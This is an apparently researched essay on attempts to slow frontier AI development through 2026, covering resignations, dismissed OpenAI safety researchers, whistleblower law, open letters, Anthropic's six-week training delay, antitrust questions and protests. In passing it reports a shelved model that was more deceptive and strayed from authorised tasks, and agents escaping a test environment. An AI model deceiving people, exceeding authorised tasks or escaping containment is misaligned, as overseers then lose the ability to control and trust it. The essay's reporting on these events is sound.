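Most of the people who left in 2024 had worked on safety. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and so belonged to the group that the 2022 appeals had targeted. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote on X that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his post reached 100 million people within two days. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's announcement. One person can account for several views, but no earlier resignation over AI safety had drawn nearly as much attention.

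Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up money made him more believable than someone who left after being paid. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. His warning was a prediction that a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners.

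Anthropic didn't dispute much of what Coxon said. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and, as paddo recounts, published a plan to keep building. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The American government was less receptive. On the day of the resignation, Axios quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause," because China would not.

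David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, the three researchers gave their version to the company's safety committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each also posted an account on X.

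Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
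| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In a public statement, OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

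OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three did, so nobody outside can judge whether the punishment was fair. Wang doesn't deny opening the email, and Korbak and Balesni don't deny talking a great deal to outsiders. The dispute is over whether their jobs allowed it. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the break-in investigation while the work was going on. If so, a breach may have been hard to avoid, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI would dismiss people for one without a warning.

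The three also denied leaking details of the Astra models' design to The Information, which published a story about it on 1 September. They said the story had damaged their own work. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Models now write out much of their reasoning before they act, so staff or software can check it for bad intentions, but newer designs may make this harder. Such a limit is worth little unless competitors accept it too, so somebody has to talk to them. The dismissals may therefore discourage the contact between companies that a joint slowdown would need.

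The dismissals also bear on the prediction that a company could not fire outspoken staff without a scandal that helped their cause. They made headlines, but OpenAI said the reason was the handling of information, and the public could not check this. Readers could therefore see the dismissals either as punishment for caring about safety or as ordinary discipline. Wang, who coined the word "pacing" in the sense popularised by the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", saw them as a warning to the remaining staff. She wrote that anybody who voiced worries or cooperated closely with outside safety organisations "could be next".

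### What the law protects

Employment in California is normally at will, meaning a company may dismiss people without giving a reason as long as the real reason is not unlawful. The state's general whistleblower statute protects staff who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. "A Right to Warn" argued that such protections are insufficient, because much of what worried its signatories was legal.

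California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The employee can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

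SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. The three dismissed researchers would probably qualify, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not. The law also does not cover warnings to the press, to the public on X or to a private evaluator such as METR. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it is little help to researchers in San Francisco. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States who report serious dangers to public safety, even if the conduct they report is legal.

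### Leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He admitted that he had long believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved. He granted that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

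Bengio could also offer jobs to people who leave. He had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero would give researchers different work, unlike Microsoft's 2023 offer, which had made it easy for them to leave OpenAI and carry on with the same work. But LawZero can't yet match the scale of Microsoft's offer. Standout researchers earn $5 million a year, so $200 million would pay 40 of them for one year and leave nothing for compute, though Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

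The best evidence for staying had come on 28 September, ten days before his appeal, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Only people inside the company could have designed and run those tests and got executives to act on the results. A company that had lost its safety staff might have released the model without noticing anything wrong.

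However, OpenAI cancelled only the release, not the research behind it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps two to six weeks longer for a new flagship than the company had planned. OpenAI had set the standard itself and could have lowered it. The break-in had also drawn the attention of state attorneys general by then, which gave executives their own reasons to be careful. The website Transformer argued in a headline that scrapping the model looked like a good call but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

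Whether someone should stay or leave probably depends on their job. A pretraining researcher who stays makes the next model arrive sooner and has little say over whether the company releases it. Someone who runs the tests that can block a release contributes less to the race and has more power to interrupt it. Bengio's appeal is addressed to people who prioritise safety, so it will probably persuade more of these testers than pretraining researchers.

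A counter-argument is that alignment researchers help companies persuade governments that the race is under control. If they all resigned together and said why, politicians might become alarmed. But much of the ordinary work of making a chatbot do what its users want can pass for alignment research, and most of the people who do it would stay, so a company could still tell politicians it had a large safety team.

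### Attention and pace

NPR reported that Coxon's departure drew attention from lawmakers and others well outside the field. Four days after the departure, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators much wider access. The Hugging Face break-in had already created pressure for this, so it is impossible to tell how much Coxon's departure contributed to the decision.

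Former employees have also strengthened the opposition outside the companies. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan to delay superintelligence to 2040. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a friend-of-the-court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Several of them then signed a letter to California's attorney general opposing OpenAI's plan to remove the nonprofit's control, Fortune reported. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees were one of several sources of pressure on the company.

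Nobody has published a measurement of how the departures affected the pace of work, but the available evidence suggests they had very little effect. At the end of May 2024, about two weeks after the leaders of the superalignment team resigned, OpenAI announced that it had begun training its next frontier model. Leike had joined Anthropic by then, and in June Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence, to build safe superintelligent AI. OpenAI did pause part of its development in 2026, but because of the break-in and before Coxon resigned.

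These cases don't settle whether departures could slow a project, because few people left and most of them had not been working on making models more capable. A test would need many capability researchers to leave at once and stay out of the field. Researchers threatened to leave in roughly those numbers only in November 2023, and they intended to continue the work at Microsoft.

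## Open letters from the 2023 pause call to "Pacing the Frontier"

A researcher gives up much less by signing an open letter than by resigning, so a letter can attract people who would never resign. It also shows politicians and the signatories how many others share a worry. But signing withholds nothing from a frontier AI project, so a letter slows the project only if someone with power over it does what the signatories ask.

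### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check.

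More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk signed, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, and so did Emad Mostaque of the image-generator company Stability AI, but the other leaders of AI companies did not. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out.

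No company announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. So OpenAI, the leading company, may have been doing roughly what the signatories wanted for part of the six months, though for its own reasons and without anyone verifying it.

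Some critics thought the signatories were worried about the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, faced a similar complaint about another statement that May. TIME quoted his answer that "societies can manage multiple risks at once".

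Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought even six months was too long and wanted governments to regulate products instead of research. Later that year Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued that algorithms and chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers would make a sudden jump when it ended.

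In September 2026, Dario Amodei gave another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is weaker against the signatories' plan for the six months, because companies can agree on audits and reporting rules without a dangerous model to study.

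The signatories also tied the pause to a date and a rival product. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for how developers might halt together, points out that calls for a moratorium were not linked to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic adopted a version of this idea in September 2023, when it promised to hold back models that were too capable for its safeguards. Advocates of an immediate halt complained that such policies let companies present continued scaling as responsible and a moratorium as extreme.

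In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no restrictions. In November the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The March letter probably helped make the subject respectable, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming officials anyway, and nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

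### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with an open letter that set no time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, signed alongside people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. The number of signatories later passed 100,000.

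Unlike the 2023 letter, this statement was aimed at a kind of system that did not yet exist, so a company could keep selling and improving its current models without exceeding the proposed limit. But the statement did not specify where that limit was or who would enforce it. The chief executives of the leading American AI companies did not sign.

### What 1,134 employees asked for

Company leaders were much more willing to sign "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories that day, all working for companies that build frontier models. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved that evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

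The website *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,386 signatories. They include Amodei; Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

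The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause." Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved. Sutskever warned that a badly executed international scheme could make things worse.

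The Google employees who petitioned in 2018 opposed their managers, but managers also signed the July 2026 statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The companies' support made it harder for politicians to dismiss the warning, but they could give it easily because the request left every company free to carry on.

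| Statement | What it asked for | Company leaders who signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Musk and Mostaque |
| May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | None from the leading American companies |
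| July 2026 | US support for tools that could pace AI development | Amodei, Sutskever and several chief scientists |

Executives have mostly signed statements that would not immediately restrain their companies. This may be self-interest, but it also fits the reason the July signatories gave, that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

They also said that the world lacks the tools to slow the frontier deliberately. A neutral body would have to verify that each company was slowing down, which nobody can yet do well across borders. The gap is smaller within the United States. The AI Futures Project argued that the government could already require American companies to pace development with "essentially no further preparation", though preparing would help. If so, the lack of tools is a weaker reason for having no US law than for having no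 treaty.

The US government has since moved slightly toward what the signatories wanted. By November the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it advocated letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The July statement may have contributed, but so may the break-in and the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation.

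### Slowing alone

The signatories argue that a company under competitive pressure can't slow down by itself and that it would achieve little if it did. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, separate these two claims: "Each company can slow its own pace of work. None can slow the others." They add that a company pausing on its own might fall years behind its rivals without making anyone safer.

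The first of their two sentences has proved correct. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its model training, and Fortune reported in late September that it was pausing again because agents had escaped another test environment. Anthropic went further in November by delaying a training run when nothing had gone wrong. Competitive pressure makes it hard to slow down, but companies have shown that they can do it for weeks at a time.

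Rosenbacke and colleagues also expected that investors who had bet on speed would "not let the companies slow down". They cited an estimate that Anthropic had signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged six weeks too short to matter but might react very differently to a year's delay.

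A lone pause may still make the world safer. A leader that stops can gain about as much time as its lead and use it to protect its models from theft. It may also influence its rivals, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then become interested in it. On 12 September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

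But that promise didn't require OpenAI to train anything more slowly, and the evaluators can't stop a project. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors have the backing of a government that can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was very concerned about the race, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

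*Who Can Say No?* recommends a more modest first step that a company can take alone within a week. The company would publish who has the authority to stop a project, whether anyone has ever tested that authority, and how long it spends building its systems and how long it spends checking them. This would not slow development, because it requires so little of the company.

### How six weeks became two or three days

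On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

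Forecasters at the AI Futures Project added the delay to their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

Anthropic makes up most of the six-week delay because its research continues. Until the training run starts in January, staff keep using existing models to find better methods, and the run can use all of them. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with further research, which is a loss only to the extent that the new model is better than the old one.

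A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. If the new model arrives *T* days late, every later milestone slips by *T*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For a six-week (42-day) delay, the slip is about 2.4 days if the new model speeds up research by 6% (*s* = 1.06), and 21 days if it doubles the speed. The full 42 days would be lost only if all research stopped for the six weeks. The AI Futures Project's simulation is much more complex, but this formula gives a delay of two or three days for a new model that is 5–8% more useful to researchers.

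In the same announcement, Amodei committed Anthropic to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even a short wait can achieve more than a single six-week delay, because it recurs with every new model and the company gives up more research progress each time as models become better researchers.

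| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

These are medians with a wide spread, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that developers observe the waits throughout the years of fastest progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. By that estimate, Amodei's proposed law would gain about a third of a year, while he had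 written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Both Amodei and the forecasters can be right about the six weeks. For a company whose rivals are a few months behind, losing six weeks is a real commercial sacrifice, even if it delays danger by only days. The delay may also matter more than those days suggest, since Anthropic meant to use it to make the next model better aligned and harder to steal. Whether it has done so should become clearer once the model exists.

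The AI Futures Project would go much further. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because its forecasters think that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes that it can be built safely. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. After reading the figures in the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85 because the planned slowdown was smaller than he had assumed.

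### Antitrust law

If one company's restraint gains only days, the next step is for several to agree on limits. In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety had already urged the companies to establish an agreed pacing framework immediately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would help but that developers could game the measure. Pachocki pointed out that perplexity would not capture progress made outside pretraining.

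An agreement of this kind could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise not to improve a product beyond a certain point looks like one. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too dangerous.

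On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they claim the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also cite "Pacing the Frontier" as a sign that the coordination began in July.

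The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and four executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. Hassabis said only that the direction was right and that the details still needed work. The subscribers may also struggle to show that anyone received a worse chatbot as a result. They accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, which is how Anthropic described its November delay. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of losing control of AI and says it "could kill us all" if private deals between the most powerful companies govern its safety.

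Amodei had foreseen the difficulty, and in his September essay he asked the government to mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Gold (2026) reported that month, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill.

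Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. The suspicion has some basis, since companies that agree to slow down can also save money and protect their positions, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which motive led them to agree.

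Antitrust specialists objected less to cooperation than to the exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them whether a joint slowdown for safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

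Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge something they plan to do. Such a letter would probably be enough for sharing test results or reporting incidents to each other. It would give little protection to an agreement to stop improving models, because private customers, who brought the September case, could still sue.

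A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. Competitors may generally lobby together for such a law, even if it would limit competition. The subscribers don't object to joint lobbying, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By addressing Washington, the July signatories therefore took the legally safest course, although it left the timing of any slowdown to a government that had not agreed to one.

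## Protests at company offices and local campaigns against data centres

Some opponents of frontier AI have protested outside company offices, while residents who don't want a data centre nearby have taken their objections to the councils that decide whether one can be built. The residents have won clearer victories, mainly because councils, unlike protesters, can refuse permission to build.

### From one hunger strike to a blockade

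In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. Wilkins quoted him in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* as saying that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days. Several national publications had covered it by then, but Anthropic had not responded, according to UnHerd (2026).

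Reichstadter's example led Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin a hunger strike with Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for a request Demis Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. He believed that a close colleague had passed his letter on to Hassabis. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, while Sheremet planned to continue. DeepMind did not respond either.

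Stop AI holds that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build. PauseAI, an older and more moderate group, would allow it once people know how to build it safely. Trazzi became an organiser of another group, Stop the AI Race, which brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's office in March 2026. Futurism reported that the protesters wanted Amodei to commit publicly to pausing development.

On 11 July, ten days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). Only about two dozen gathered outside OpenAI's office on 20 October, but that was a Tuesday walkout with rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses, so the size of one crowd is weak evidence of support for the protest. The walkout's organiser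 was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had launched in August to press for federal legislation (KQED, 2026, *Freeze AI Now*).

Protesters first obstructed Anthropic's business, briefly, on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people rallied outside the headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Around noon, dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway, and private guards could not persuade them to leave, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Police arrested four people at about 2:30 p.m. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) identified one of them as Reichstadter. A police lieutenant said the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

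The crowd in San Francisco wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better versions of themselves. In New York that day, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq exchange. Their group, Stop Funding Billionaires, was more worried about pension funds buying into an AI bubble (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*). All these protests were non-violent, unlike the attack on Sam Altman's home.

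Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November. He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The easiest for Anthropic to meet is putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. It could meet another by halting its AI research and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Two more depend on governments: a ratified treaty that halts AI research, and an order from California or the federal government that halts recursive self-improvement in the country. The other four don't depend on any concession, and one of them is that his health falls below limits he has set.

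A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four days, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with him at a table of empty plates. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was still refusing food on 2 December, his tenth day. Evidently, nobody had met any of his conditions by then.

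### How a protest might slow a company

A protester outside an office cannot withhold anything that a frontier AI project needs, so the protest has to influence people who can. The nearest are the staff, who pass it on their way to work. Callender said that the Anthropic employees he had talked to were sympathetic, according to a second-hand report in InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), but sympathy alone does not slow a project. The Google staff of 2018 had leverage because they signed their names and some of them resigned. No one has publicly credited a protest outside an AI company with making them quit, and Coxon joined the crowd after he had already left.

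A hunger strike is also meant to attract the press. Someone who goes without food for weeks is probably sincere, which may lead readers to take the danger more seriously. Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). In 2025 one sceptic predicted that the coverage would mostly reach people who already agreed, because AI safety was not yet a public issue. That objection is weaker now that Coxon's resignation has drawn so much attention.

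Reichstadter has pointed to the Birmingham campaign of 1963, when the arrest of thousands of schoolchildren changed national opinion and helped bring about the Civil Rights Act. But the injustice in Birmingham was visible in pictures of police using dogs and fire hoses on children. In San Francisco, the police issued four tickets, and the catastrophe that the protesters fear has not happened.

Protests might also put off recruits. But if they do so at only one company, a researcher who turns down Anthropic can join OpenAI, and the work goes on there. Callender seems to have thought of this, since he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agrees to it.

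Investors look like the least promising audience. The protesters warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, but Pho noted that Anthropic had already said in its own prospectus that such systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares anyway, in the largest public offering ever. To influence them, a blockade would have to create a new risk for them, such as long interruptions or a ban, but this one only closed a doorway for about two and a half hours.

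The protesters also have trouble choosing what to demand. Anthropic could print a warning label and still train its models just as fast, while a halt to all AI research would end its main business. Trazzi looked for something that Hassabis might accept within weeks, which was a reasonable way to get a first concession, but a concession that a company can make so quickly is unlikely to slow it down much.

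Some people who share the strikers' fears opposed the hunger strikes. They argued that nobody should risk their life without carefully working out how it would change the outcome, and that a person whose allies disagree has probably got this wrong. Bostrom and colleagues gave similar advice to anyone considering a drastic step alone, though in a hunger strike most of the harm would fall on the striker.

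### Did the hunger strike delay a training run?

On the eighth day of Callender's strike, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next training run. There are several reasons not to attribute the postponement to the strike.

Anthropic had been moving in this direction for months. In June Fortune described a post by two Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, as urging an industry-wide pause. Amodei published his essay on pacing in September. Davis reported that earlier in November, before the blockade and the strike, Anthropic had disclosed in its share offering filing that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. The postponed run had been due to start in November, so executives may have decided to delay it before Callender arrived.

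Protests had also become so frequent that almost any announcement Anthropic made at the end of November would have come soon after one, even by coincidence. Opponents had gathered outside its office in March and July and at least twice in the week of the share offering. Reichstadter's hunger strike in 2025 lasted 30 days without any visible result, so a hunger strike is clearly not enough by itself.

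None of this rules out a small effect. Executives may have found it easier to explain a delay to shareholders while the dangers were in the news. Internal emails or an account from someone who took part in the decision would be better evidence. Diane Greene's remarks to her staff are evidence of this kind about Google's exit from Project Maven. Amodei gave other reasons for the delay and met none of Callender's conditions.

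### The vote in Peculiar, Missouri

Opponents of a data centre usually have a much clearer target, because the developer needs a vote or a permit from local officials. In Peculiar, a small town south of Kansas City, Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data centre called Project Harper. The company had required non-disclosure agreements that stopped elected representatives from sharing details of the project with their constituents, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026).

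Residents found out about the project and began to organise early in 2024. They objected to the use of the land, the effect on the environment and the lack of consultation. A resident of Chesterton, Indiana, who had successfully opposed a similar project there, gave them the "No Data Center" materials from her campaign. In October 2024 Peculiar's elected council, the Board of Aldermen, voted to remove data centres from the list of permitted land uses, which effectively ended the project.

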